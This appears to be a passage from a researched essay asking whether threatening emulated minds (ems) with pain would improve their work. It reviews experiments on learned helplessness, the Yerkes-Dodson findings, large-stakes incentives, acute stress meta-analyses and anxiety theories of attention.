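An em packing virtual boxes might know how to avoid punishment. If Caplan's trial copies showed that it could pack 500 a day, it could avoid pain every day by packing 500, much as a dog in the escape group could end each shock with its panel. In research, one copy might solve a problem in a day while an equally good copy took a month, because the first happened to try the right idea sooner. A quota based on the trial would then often punish copies for bad luck. Unclear standards could have a similar effect, since a worker that does not know what the owner counts as good work cannot tell how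 to prevent the pain.

Suppose careful work avoids punishment on 60% of days and careless work on 50%. Care does help, but Δ*P* is only 0.10. After *n* days of each, chance alone would make the observed difference vary with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The worker would need about 196 days of each before a difference of 0.10 reached twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Until then, punishment that partly depends on the worker's actions could feel completely random.

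Complex work may make punishment feel uncontrollable and so produce helplessness, but nobody has tested this on skilled workers under threat. The closest experiment is in Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, in which 93 people played a computer game. Players tried to keep one slider inside a target zone by moving two others, without knowing how the three affected each other. They lost one point for each move and earned five for each time step in the zone. During training, half the players had sliders with weak, erratic effects and a lot of random movement. In the test, all players had the same, more reliable sliders. Those who had trained with little control made about 4.6 fewer moves per 30-step round and were in the zone less often. The size of the zone, which affected how often players earned points, made no clear difference to how much they moved the sliders.

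So weak control, not just a complete lack of it, can make people less active in a task they must first figure out. But losing a point is a mild punishment. The experiment also changed the strength of the sliders and the amount of noise together, so it cannot show which one mattered. Moving less may also have been a reasonable response to the training, at least until players noticed that the sliders now worked better.

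To apply this to ems, we have to assume that pain would add to the effect, that repeated punishment would renew a state that wears off in rats within days, and that human brains, and therefore ems, respond to control much as male rats' brains do. Past success might protect an em, as it protected the dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier. Ems copied from the most productive people would remember long careers in which their efforts usually succeeded, and might keep trying for longer than students in a laboratory.

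The worker's beliefs about control matter too. *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* found that people's sense of control predicted their emotional reactions to stressors beyond the control they actually had. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, note that people may attribute a lack of control to themselves or their surroundings, and may see the cause as lasting or temporary. An em that blames one unlucky project might carry on as before, while one that decides it is bad at research might give up early on the next fault, even if it could still think clearly enough to find it.

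An owner could make punishment more controllable by basing it on things the em can always do, such as working a set number of hours or running every test. But an em can do all of those things and still not solve the problem.

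## Does strong pressure harm hard tasks more than easy ones?

A threat of punishment may be too severe to work well, even when a worker can always avoid the punishment. The classic evidence comes from *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, in which Yerkes and Dodson (1908) shocked mice for choosing the wrong box. They found that the best strength of shock depended on how hard the boxes were to tell apart, although people often cite the experiment as showing that moderate pressure is best.

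### Forty mice and two boxes

Each mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one, which often swapped sides. The white box led to its nest. If the mouse started into the black one, the experimenter shocked its feet. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it went three days without an error, and Yerkes and Dodson counted the trials it had needed before its errors stopped. They varied the difficulty by changing how much light entered the boxes. The white box was much brighter than the black one in the easy version and only slightly brighter in the hard version.

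| Task | Shocks tried (units) | Mice per shock strength | Best shock | Average trials needed at best shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 135, 195, 255, 375, 420 | 4 | 420 | 42.5 |
| Medium | about 125, 300, 500 | 4 | about 300 | 80 |
| Hard | 135, 195, 255, 375 | 2 | 195 | 120 |

Yerkes and Dodson began with the medium task, and expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks were strong enough to injure the mice. But the mice took an average of 155 trials at about 500 units, nearly twice as many as at 300. At 125 units, only one of the four mice had learned the task after 20 days. On the easy task, learning mostly got faster as the shock got stronger, from 82.5 trials at 135 units to 42.5 at 420. The clearest contrast is between 195 and 375 units, which they tried on both the easy and the hard task. The stronger shock cut the average from 65 trials to 55 on the easy task,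 but slowed learning on the hard one.

They noticed that mice given strong shocks chose just as quickly as the others but less carefully, which may be the reason. Haste does little harm when one box is obviously brighter, but a hurried choice is more likely to be wrong when the boxes look nearly alike and the mouse has to compare them. Muenzinger's rats, which received mild shocks, seemed to pause and look for longer, so shock may make an animal more careful up to a point and less careful beyond it.

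All of this rests on only forty mice, and the result for the hard task rests on eight of them, two at each shock strength. On the medium task, Yerkes and Dodson tried only three widely spaced shocks, and they admitted that they might have missed the best one. If it was about 200 units, the medium and hard tasks would have had the same best shock. They thought this unlikely, because they had trained more than two hundred other mice under various conditions. On the easy task they never went above 420 units, the most they considered safe once they could measure the current properly. So nobody knows whether the 500-unit shock that slowed learning on the medium task would also have slowed it on the easy one.

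The hard task was also hard only because the boxes were difficult to tell apart by sight. The mice didn't have to hold anything in mind, change their approach or come up with an idea. And since every mouse worked under threat of shock, the experiment cannot show whether punishment is better or worse than reward. Taken at face value, the result implies that an owner of ems should use milder threats for harder work, which counts against the horrible pain Caplan describes but not against punishment in general.

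### How a result about shocks became a law of arousal

*The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) reports that Yerkes and Dodson each repeated the finding separately, and that most psychologists then ignored it for decades. In 1957 Broadhurst tested it with modern statistics. He put rats under water and had them choose the right way out. The rats learned an easy visual choice fastest under the most stress, but learned a harder one best at an intermediate level. They were trying to escape an unpleasant situation, whereas Yerkes and Dodson's mice were trying to avoid a shock for a mistake, so the pattern is not limited to punishment. Harry Harlow saw a more extreme effect in monkeys. Intense pain could help them learn a simple avoidance response, but it stopped them from solving any moderately complex problem.

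In the 1950s two other psychologists, Donald Hebb and Elizabeth Duffy, described a simpler curve, shaped like an upside-down U, in which performance rises with arousal and then falls. Arousal means how alert or worked up someone is, whatever the cause. Neither mentioned Yerkes and Dodson or made an exception for easy tasks, but from the 1960s researchers and textbooks called this curve the "Yerkes-Dodson law" anyway. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traced how far the law had moved from its original subject, the effect of a stimulus's strength on how fast an animal forms a habit.

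The single curve is harder to test than the original claim. If more pressure improves someone's work, a defender of the curve can say the person was below the peak, and if the work gets worse, that the person was above it. The curve predicts something only if we know beforehand where the peak is. Diamond and colleagues add that the curve fits badly with memory for frightening events, which can be vivid and last for decades. The original law leaves room for this, because strong emotion can help with simple learning. But a clear memory of an attack doesn't show that the person could think clearly during it.

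Later work has not settled what makes a task vulnerable to strong pressure. *The effects of punishment intensity and stimulus characteristics on discriminative escape conditioning* (Clark, 1971) found the upside-down U only under some conditions. The best intensity seemed to depend on which features of the stimuli stood out, not just on how hard the task was. A computer model of the visual system in *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing* reproduced the original pattern. As signal strength was increased throughout the model, it performed best on easy images at high settings and on difficult ones at medium settings. This shows that a fairly simple mechanism could produce the effect, but not that the same mechanism operates in frightened animals.

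### Losing the clues that matter

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed the more general explanation that strong emotion reduces the number of cues, or pieces of information, that a mind uses at once. Cues at the edge of attention drop out first, so performance improves if they are distractions and gets worse if the task needs them.

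Suppose a programmer notices ten things when calm, six under moderate pressure and two under strong pressure. Correcting a misspelt name requires only two of them, the error message and the line it points to. Tracing a fault that appears when two parts of a program run at once requires six. Suppose also that a programmer who noticed exactly the right things would score 100 on the easy job and 70 on the hard one. Each distraction costs 5 points and each missed clue costs 15. If pressure removes all the distractions before any of the clues, the scores are:

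| Pressure | Things noticed | Easy job (2 clues) | Hard job (6 clues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 − (8 × 5) = 60 | 70 − (4 × 5) = 50 |
| Moderate | 6 | 100 − (4 × 5) = 80 | 70 |
| Strong | 2 | 100 | 70 − (4 × 15) = 10 |

The easy job keeps improving with pressure, while the hard one improves and then collapses, which is the pattern Yerkes and Dodson reported.

The example assumes that the programmer can tell clues from distractions. On an unfamiliar problem, the most useful clue may look like a distraction, such as an odd timestamp in another program's log. If the programmer ignores that clue first, moderate pressure leaves five clues and one distraction. The score is then 70 − 15 − 5 = 50, no better than with no pressure. On this account, pressure should do the most harm where nobody yet knows what is relevant, as in much research.

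The theory fits the original mouse experiments less well. The hard task had a smaller difference in brightness than the easy one, but it did not obviously involve more cues. Cues are also harder to count in real work than in an invented example, so when a task goes badly under stress, anyone can say afterwards that it must have needed many cues.

### Is it fear, or just high stakes?

Easterbrook's account does not require pain. If a large reward narrows attention as much as a threat does, then the problem with Caplan's scheme is the size of the stakes, and a huge bonus could do similar damage.

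In 1962 the psychologist Sam Glucksberg tested this with the candle problem. People get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Glucksberg offered some participants $5 for being among the fastest quarter and $20 for being the fastest. They did better than participants who weren't offered money when the tacks lay outside the box, which made it easier to see the box as a shelf, but worse when the tacks were in the box.

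Ramm, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2014), in *Incentives and creativity in groups*, could not reproduce the harm. They used only the harder version, with a top prize of about $167. Among people working alone, 72% of those offered prizes solved it within 15 minutes, compared with 77% of those offered none. Solvers took an average of 6.5 minutes with prizes and 5.4 minutes without. Both differences are in the direction Glucksberg would expect, but with 79 people either could easily be chance. Pairs did slightly better with prizes than without. Ramm and colleagues' version may also have been easier, because they supplied a box of matches instead of a matchbook, and a matchbox can hold a candle too.

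In the main experiment of *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009), 87 people in rural India played six games that called on creativity, concentration or motor skill. Depending on their group, they could earn 4, 40 or 400 rupees for a very good performance in each game. The largest prize was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. The 4-rupee group performed that well in 26% of games, the 40-rupee group in 22% and the 400-rupee group in only 6%. Nobody in the 400-rupee group did so in the creative game, which involved fitting nine metal pieces into a frame.

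This is good evidence that a very large reward can hurt, but poor evidence that it hurts complex work more. Ariely and colleagues had expected the concentration games to hold up better than the others, and found no clear difference between types of game. Their second experiment separates the types better. They gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two four-minute tasks, each for up to $30 and then for up to $300, or in the reverse order. One task was to press two keys alternately, and the other was to find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10. The larger reward improved key-pressing and made the arithmetic worse. (Their 2005 working paper describes Yerkes and Dodson's law as a law of arousal, and calls the mice rats.)

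Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, gave 149 people the same arithmetic task, along with anagrams. People paid five times as much per answer solved about two more problems, on an average of about 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine earlier studies comparing larger and smaller rewards had mixed results, and the two researchers worried that journals had not published experiments that found no effect. Their best-paid participant earned only 63 euros, so they did not test rewards as large as a month's money.

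Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, did test that, with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered reasoning questions that people often get wrong, for a bonus of up to $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical month's income for them, and it made them take about 40% longer. Accuracy improved reliably only on questions with a tempting wrong answer, and did not clearly fall on any of the questions. Perhaps these students escaped harm because they could slow down, while the Indian players had a time limit or a fixed number of attempts. Still, most of the extra effort was wasted. Enke and colleagues suggest that many students lacked the right way to look at the problem, which a bonus could not give them.

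*Reducing cheap talk?* summarises two older reviews, which agree that payment helps mainly where extra effort helps. In one, which covered 131 experiments, payment was less likely to improve judgement and choice than memory, clerical work or watching for a signal. This is a weaker claim than Glucksberg's, because it means that pressure often brings little improvement on tasks that need judgement, while harm is less common and harder to reproduce.

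These results don't rule out fear, since people might dread missing out on a month's spending money. An audience can be frightening too. In a third experiment, Ariely and colleagues had 39 students solve sets of three anagrams for the same modest pay, sometimes in private and sometimes standing in front of the group. They solved an average of 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 in public. In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, three monkeys had to reach quickly and accurately for a target. All three succeeded less often when offered a rare jackpot than when offered a merely large reward. Fear of the usual kind is a less natural explanation for this result.

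Practice and selection may also protect performance when stakes are high. In *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, Macera (2025) found that workers who had practised a task or chosen it themselves performed better on average for large rewards than for a smaller one, mainly because a larger share of these workers responded well to the larger reward. An em's owner could copy experienced people and test which of them work well under pressure. But Macera offered workers money, and people who perform well for a large bonus may not perform well under a threat of pain.

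## What does acute stress do to working memory and flexible thinking?

Experiments with large prizes raise the stakes of the task itself, so a change in score could come from extra effort, fear or both. Stress researchers usually separate the two by putting people through something unpleasant and then giving them an unrelated test with little or nothing at stake. Their results are therefore fairly direct evidence on Hanson's claim that stress makes it harder to think clearly.

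### How laboratories produce stress and measure its effects

The best-known method of inducing acute stress, the Trier Social Stress Test, simulates a stressful job interview. In the version described in *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect*, volunteers get three minutes to prepare a speech about their qualifications. They deliver it to two experimenters in white coats, who ignore any attempt to engage them. After five minutes, the experimenters unexpectedly ask them to count aloud backwards from 2081 in steps of 13. Volunteers who make a mistake must start again, and the experimenters urge them to go faster however well they are doing. A camera records everything, supposedly for experts to judge later, and the volunteers aren't told when the test will end.

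The main alternative is the cold pressor test, in which people keep a hand in ice water. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) rated the severity of such methods from 0 to 4 in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*. A distressing film scores 0, ice water 1, ice water with someone watching 2, and the Trier test 3. Only ordeals such as spending an hour as a mock prisoner of war score 4.

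The 3-back task is a common test of working memory. A new digit appears every two seconds, and the person presses one key if it matches the digit three places back and another key if it doesn't. After 7, 2, 9, a second 7 is a match, and the person must then compare the next digit with the 2.

Psychologists often divide inhibition into two abilities. Response inhibition is the ability to hold back a movement. In the stop-signal task, people press a key whenever a certain item appears, unless they get an occasional signal not to. Cognitive inhibition is the ability to ignore distracting information. In one task, people report which way the middle arrow in a row points while ignoring the arrows on either side. Researchers often measure cognitive flexibility with the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people sort cards by a rule, such as colour, that later changes. An inflexible person keeps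 sorting by the old rule.

*Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* points out that experiments with the Trier test measure working memory only after the speech and arithmetic are over, because nobody can do a 3-back task while giving a speech. An em under a standing threat would have to work while the threat lasted, which is closer to experiments in which people may receive a shock at any moment.

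### The 2016 meta-analysis

Shields and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 people, nearly all young adults. A negative effect in the table means stress made performance worse. The intervals give the plausible range of the true average effect.

| Ability | Experiments | Effect of stress (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 6 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
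| Cognitive inhibition | about 16 | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | 6 | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

The flexibility result matters most for complex work, because it covers anagrams and word-association puzzles as well as switching between rules, but it is also one of the least certain. The six experiments averaged 47 people each, and Shields and colleagues calculated that an experiment would need about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.30. With 47 people split into two groups, the chance is about one in six. About one such experiment in seven would find the stressed group ahead by luck, so it is not surprising that the published results conflict.

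Shields and colleagues had enough working memory experiments to test when stress impairs it most. On demanding tasks, such as 3-back or tests that push people to the limit of what they can remember, the effect was −0.30. On easier tasks it was −0.05, which could be due to chance. This is better evidence than Yerkes and Dodson's mouse experiments that stress does more harm as mental demands grow, because the harder tasks here required people to keep more in mind. But the comparison is mostly between different experiments, and the difference became borderline significant once Shields and colleagues accounted for how carefully each experiment was done.

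Harsher stressors also impaired working memory more, with each step on the severity scale adding about −0.13 to the effect. Better-controlled experiments, which for example excluded smokers and people on medication and gave volunteers time to settle in, found larger impairments too. The estimated effect for a demanding task in a well-controlled experiment was −0.52. However, the score for experimental control included the severity of the stressor, so part of this larger effect may come from harsher stressors rather than better measurement. Stress appeared to impair men's working memory more than women's, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for experimental control. Many of the most careful experiments had tested only men, to avoid variation from the menstrual cycle and contraceptive pills.

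### Does stress help people stop?

Shields and colleagues proposed that stress weakens control over thoughts but strengthens control over movements. Attention is then captured by whatever is most striking, such as a judge's blank stare, while the body becomes better at starting and stopping on cue. This would suit an animal that has to fight or flee. A stressed em might cling to a wrong theory about a software fault but quickly take its finger off the key when a warning appears.

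The improvement in stopping is the weakest part of this account. Roos and colleagues objected that the meta-analysis had grouped unlike tasks and included experiments that never confirmed a rise in the stress hormone cortisol. They were especially worried about an experiment by Chajut and Algom, which had the largest sample and the largest benefit. It used difficult tests to stress people, who could compare their scores with other people's, and Roos and colleagues doubted that this counted as social stress.

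In *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas repeated the analysis without that experiment, and the benefit fell from 0.30 to 0.20 but remained reliable. They also tried leaving out the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. That left four experiments and a benefit of 0.19, which could be due to chance. Confirming a rise in cortisol made no clear difference to the results. They could not explain why stress improved performance on the stop-signal task in one laboratory and worsened it in another.

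Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, challenged the sorting of tasks more directly. Shields and colleagues had counted four experiments as tests of attention in which people press a key for every item except one. Dang thought this task plainly measured stopping. When he added the four experiments to the others on stopping, the estimated benefit of stress shrank to 0.06. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that mistakes on this task come mainly from wandering attention, and that stress had impaired it about as much as other attention tasks. The second argument is circular, because it relies partly on the effects of stress to sort the tasks, and the sorting is supposed to show that stress affects the two kinds differently. Shields did agree that the effect of stress on inhibition remains unsettled.

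Dang accepted that acute stress impairs working memory and flexible thinking, but noted that its pooled effect was only −0.06 in five experiments where people simply repeated a list in the order they heard it. He suggested that stress may spare the storage of information but impair the ability to manipulate it. Tracing a fault through a program requires a lot of this kind of manipulation.

The dispute also affects how to explain the losses. A volunteer who has just been humiliated may be annoyed with the experimenters and stop trying, or may still be brooding about the speech. Shields and colleagues considered annoyance unlikely because it would not improve stopping, but that argument depends on how strong the evidence is that stress does improve it. Shields and Yonelinas noted that the stressors are also mentally demanding, since the Trier arithmetic taxes working memory and keeping an arm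 in ice water requires constant inhibition. Some of the loss after a Trier test could therefore be due to tiredness.

### Newer experiments and older people

Later experiments are also inconsistent. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* reported that stress made men, but not women, less flexible in their thinking, whereas *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* found that stress briefly helped people switch between tasks.

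Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, tested 86 male students twice, at least a week apart, on working memory, stopping, ignoring distractions and switching. Just before the second session, about half of them took a group version of the Trier test. The unstressed men got better at the 3-back task with practice, and the stressed men did not. Stress had no clear effect on the other three abilities. Guo and colleagues had calculated that 34 people would be enough, but that assumed a medium-sized effect. If the true effect on flexibility is −0.30, they could easily have missed it.

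Guo and colleagues also list experiments in which stress improved working memory. In one of them, reported in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), 21 pilots took the Trier test and 21 others took a harmless version. The hardest memory task was 2-back, which Shields and colleagues would have classed as easy, so the result does not contradict the finding that stress mainly hurts working memory when the load is high.

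Older people seem to cope better. Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, reviewed 22 studies of people aged about 60 or more and could pool results from 12. The effect on working memory was +0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.33. They call this an enhancement, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no effect. The combined effect on problem solving, flexibility and inhibition was +0.07, with a very wide interval. Stress did make older people somewhat worse at remembering things such as word lists and pictures (−0.26).

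One of the reviewers, Ulrike Rimmele, suggests in the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Elderly people deal surprisingly well with stress* that older people may have learned to handle stress over a lifetime. Their brains also have fewer cortisol receptors in some regions. If experience protects people, an owner of ems could copy veterans, or let copies gain experience before putting them under pressure. If the protection comes from an ageing brain, copies of older people may also have the other drawbacks of age. Only three of the 51 experiments in the 2016 meta-analysis had participants whose average age was outside 18 to 29, so it provides little evidence about people in mid-career, whom an owner might most want to copy.

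Mental health may matter as well as age. A review covered in the Neuroscience News article *Stress Hampers Emotional Regulation in Anxiety, Depression & BPD* found that stress impairs working memory more in people with depression, including people whose symptoms are too mild for a diagnosis. Each new threat might therefore impair working memory more in an em already made miserable by its work.

### What stress hormones do to the prefrontal cortex

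The body responds to the judges in two waves. In the first, the nerves that prepare it for sudden effort trigger the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood. These hormones do not enter the brain from the blood, but they can influence it through the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the internal organs. The brain also releases its own noradrenaline and dopamine. In the second, slower wave, the adrenal glands release cortisol, which does enter the brain. It binds to receptors in several regions, including the prefrontal cortex, which working memory depends on.

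The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has used experiments on animals to explain how the first wave could disrupt working memory:

1. To keep a digit in mind after it has left the screen, a group of prefrontal neurons has to go on exciting one another.
2. Moderate amounts of noradrenaline strengthen the connections between these neurons, and moderate amounts of dopamine quieten activity that has nothing to do with the task.
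3. Under stress, both chemicals rise too far. Noradrenaline starts to act on other receptors, which respond only to high concentrations, and the excess dopamine overstimulates its own.
4. These signals open channels that let potassium out of the neurons near their connections. The connections weaken, the neurons stop exciting one another, and the digit is lost.
5. Meanwhile, the same chemicals strengthen regions that handle habits and quick emotional reactions, so these have more influence over what the person does.

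Too little noradrenaline or dopamine also impairs working memory, as in someone who is half asleep, so performance follows an upside-down U. Researchers can raise or lower these chemicals directly in animals, which makes this curve easier to test than the general one for arousal. Mikneviciute and colleagues report that cortisol and mental performance seem to follow a similar curve. The results of *Witnessing their mother’s acute and prolonged stress affects executive functioning in children*, in which children watched their mothers take the Trier test, also loosely fit this pattern. Children who felt mildly stressed were more accurate at switching between categories, while those with larger cortisol responses were less accurate. As a group, though, the children of stressed mothers did no worse than children whose mothers were not stressed.

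The two waves peak at different times, so an experiment's result may depend on when the test begins. In a systematic review, Geißler, Friehs and Domes proposed that noradrenaline impairs working memory for about the first ten minutes after stress, and that cortisol impairs it from about 25 minutes onwards. A test given between these periods might show little or no impairment.

Shields and colleagues instead found that the loss in working memory grew by about 0.006 for each minute after the stressor began, or 0.18 over half an hour. They also doubted that cortisol was mainly responsible. Even a small dose of cortisol in a pill raises cortisol levels four or five times as much as a stressful experience does, yet on average such pills did not impair executive functions. The pills did impair working memory within the first hour, but soon afterwards they improved it. The losses after stress were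 also not clearly greater in experiments where stress raised cortisol more. Shields and colleagues suggested that immune signals might be partly responsible, because these peak later than cortisol and can impair working memory. Their analysis compared delays across different experiments, so Shields and Yonelinas later recommended varying the delay within a single experiment.

### What this would cost in a day's work

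Converting an effect size into lost working time requires knowing how much workers' output varies. Suppose the standard deviation of output among programmers is a quarter of their average output, and that stress lowers output by as many standard deviations as it lowers test scores. An effect of −0.20 would then reduce output by 5%, equivalent to losing 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. An effect of −0.30 would be equivalent to losing 36 minutes, and −0.52 about an hour. These figures also assume that the loss lasts all day, whereas the experiments measured it soon after a single stressor.

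Small drops in accuracy can add up when each step of a job depends on the one before. If a calm programmer gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, the whole job succeeds 67% of the time. If stress lowers that to 97% per step, the job succeeds only 54% of the time, unless the programmer catches the mistakes.

The laboratory results mostly leave out the extra effort that Caplan expected from threats, since participants had to face the judges however well they did on the 3-back task. Effort would have to rise by about 15% to make up for the loss of an hour a day. So the measured effects are too small to refute Caplan where workers would otherwise slack off, but large enough that threats would do more harm than good to the performance of workers who are already trying.

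Caplan's "horrible pain" would also be far worse than a rude interview panel. One of the closest experiments put Special Forces candidates through a mock captivity exercise. The effect size for repeating lists of digits was −0.70, much worse than in the other experiments with the same simple task. But the sample was so small that the true effect could have been zero or twice as large.

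## How do anxiety and worry use up attention?

People tested after a Trier test have already finished the unpleasant part, but an em whose owner will judge its output tonight may worry about it all day. Psychologists who study anxiety have tried to work out how such worry interferes with thinking, and why the interference often doesn't show up in people's scores.

### From worry to attention

In 1992 Michael Eysenck and Manuel Calvo proposed processing efficiency theory, in which worry has two opposite effects. Worried thoughts occupy part of working memory, leaving less for the task. But worry is also unpleasant, so people try to escape it by working harder or finding a method that makes the task easier. This can keep their performance from dropping as long as they can still increase their effort.

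Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues (2007), in *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance*, developed this into a broader account called attentional control theory. They thought the older theory was vague about which mental abilities suffer, and it did not cover the finding that distractions, especially threatening ones, disrupt anxious people more than others. The newer theory is based on two systems that direct attention. One serves a person's goals, as when a programmer scans a log for a particular error code. The other responds to whatever stands out, such as a slamming door. Anxiety strengthens the second system at the expense of the first, and worry acts as an additional, internal distraction.

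Eysenck and colleagues argued that loosening concentration makes sense in danger, because someone who concentrates completely on one thing may miss a threat from another direction. They therefore expected anxiety to loosen concentration even when no threat is in sight. Easterbrook, by contrast, expected strong emotion to shut out distractions first. Eysenck and colleagues expected anxiety to impair inhibition and task switching most, since both consist largely of controlling attention, and to impair the updating of working memory less.

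### Why the cost can stay hidden

Both theories distinguish how well someone performs from how efficiently they do it:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{performance}}{\text{effort}}$$

Suppose a programmer is expected to fix 12 faults a day and can put in at most 100 units of effort a day, and that anxiety lowers efficiency by a quarter.

| Job | State | Effort | Faults fixed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
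| Easy | Calm | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Easy | Anxious | 80 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Hard | Calm | 90 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Hard | Anxious | 100 (the limit) | 10 | 0.10 |

A boss who counts only fixed faults sees no harm on the easy job. On the hard job, the anxious programmer would need 120 units to keep up, and doesn't have them. This is why Eysenck and colleagues predicted that anxiety would do more visible damage as tasks became more demanding. In this example, Caplan would be right if a threat pushed the programmer to the limit on the easy job, because output would rise from 12 fixed faults to 15 despite the lost efficiency.

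Effort is much harder to measure than performance, so researchers often use time instead. For example, *The Adverse Effect of Anxiety on Dynamic Anticipation Performance* describes a score that divides response time by accuracy. Someone who takes 2 seconds per answer and gets 80% right scores 2.5, and someone who takes 2.4 seconds for the same accuracy scores 3, which is worse. In the experiments in *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness*, people had to look away from a cue that suddenly appeared. Anxious people made no more errors than others but took longer to look the right way, particularly if the cue was threatening.

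A person who dreads mistakes may choose to take more care, so a slow answer does not prove that worry has used up capacity. Other methods give better evidence. In several experiments that Eysenck and colleagues reviewed, people worked on a main task while responding as fast as they could to an occasional signal. Anxious people did as well as others on the main task but responded more slowly to the signal, which suggests that they had less capacity left over. In studies of reading, anxious people understood a text as well as others did but looked back at earlier passages more often. When the text moved forward at a fixed pace, so that they could not look back, they murmured the words to themselves.

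Calvo and Eysenck also each offered people money for doing well at a mental task. The offer generally improved performance in people low in anxiety but not in those high in it. One explanation is that the anxious people were already working near their limit, although the money may also have given them something else to worry about. Either way, the result suggests that an owner may not get better work from a frightened em by raising the stakes.

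The idea of hidden effort also makes the theory harder to refute, because it can explain both worse performance by anxious people, when their extra effort was not enough, and equal performance, when it was. Independent measures of effort could solve this problem, but they disagree. Anxious people often report trying harder, whereas measurements of the heart and circulation during the task usually show no difference. According to *Trait Anxiety, Emotion Regulation, and Metacognitive Beliefs*, advocates of the theory now consider a single, overall notion of efficiency too simple.

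### Are anxious people worse at thinking?

Moran's 2016 meta-analysis, *Anxiety and Working Memory*, covers 177 samples with 22,061 people. Excluding 20 extreme results, anxious people scored 0.31 standard deviations lower on working memory than less anxious people (95% interval 0.26 to 0.36). This would put the average anxious person at about the 38th percentile of the less anxious group. The deficit was larger in people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder (0.37) than in anxious people without a diagnosis (0.25).

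The detailed results only partly fit attentional control theory. Under the theory, tests that require people to remember items while doing something else should show a larger deficit than simple repetition of a list, but the deficits were −0.35 and −0.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tests that involve constant updating, such as 3-back, showed a deficit of −0.29, which is not clearly smaller than the others.

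*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* (Shi, Sharpe and Abbott, 2019) found more support for the theory in 58 studies. Anxious people were worse at inhibition and switching, but not at updating. They were slower but not less accurate, and their deficit was larger under heavy mental load. The overall estimate of −0.58 may be inflated, because some studies relied on people's reports of their own attention. *Anxiety disorders and executive functions* (Majeed, Chua and colleagues, 2023) pooled tests of people with anxiety disorders and also found slower responses without a general loss of accuracy. In some conditions the patients were more accurate than healthy people.

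The largest of these syntheses, *Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning* (Lopez, Lohmann and colleagues, 2025), combined 223 studies with 50,987 people and found almost no relationship between repetitive negative thinking (worry and brooding) and performance on tests of executive functions. The correlation was −0.07, so differences in one accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in the other. Correcting for imprecise tests did not make it much stronger. The samples may explain part of the contrast with Moran's result. More than half of Moran's samples were clinical, whereas only 14% of the people in the newer synthesis had a diagnosis. Moran also compared only the highest and lowest levels of anxiety when a study had several.

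Even a strong correlation would not show that fear impairs thinking. Someone who struggles to keep several things in mind may make more mistakes, hear more criticism and become anxious as a result. Poor control of attention could also make it harder to drop a worry. Many people with anxiety disorders are also depressed, which might affect both their mood and their test scores. Lopez and colleagues looked at studies that tested the same people twice. They found that worry did not reliably predict later executive functioning, but only six samples, with 503 people, tested this. Executive functioning did not reliably predict later worry either.

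These studies also don't quite match the question about ems, because they mostly compare people who tend to worry with people who don't, often when neither group has anything special to fear. A habitual worrier may be calm during a memory test, while a normally cheerful em may be terrified of its next evaluation.

### Waiting for a shock

To find out what fear does to a person, researchers have to switch it on and off. In the threat-of-shock procedure, people do a task during alternating periods when they may receive an electric shock at any moment and periods when they are safe. Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, pointed out that each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in personality or intelligence cannot explain the result. People are also tested while they are anxious, rather than while recovering.

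The shocks are rare and don't depend on how well people perform, so trying harder can't prevent them. Because this removes the incentive that Caplan relies on, the procedure is a good test of whether fear takes up capacity. For the same reason, it can't show whether the incentive would outweigh the loss of capacity.

Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2012), in *Describing the interplay between anxiety and cognition*, used the threat of shock with three versions of a memory task. People compared each letter with the one shown one, two or three letters earlier (1-back, 2-back and 3-back). The threat made them less accurate at 1-back and 2-back but made no clear difference at 3-back. They also became less anxious as the task got harder.

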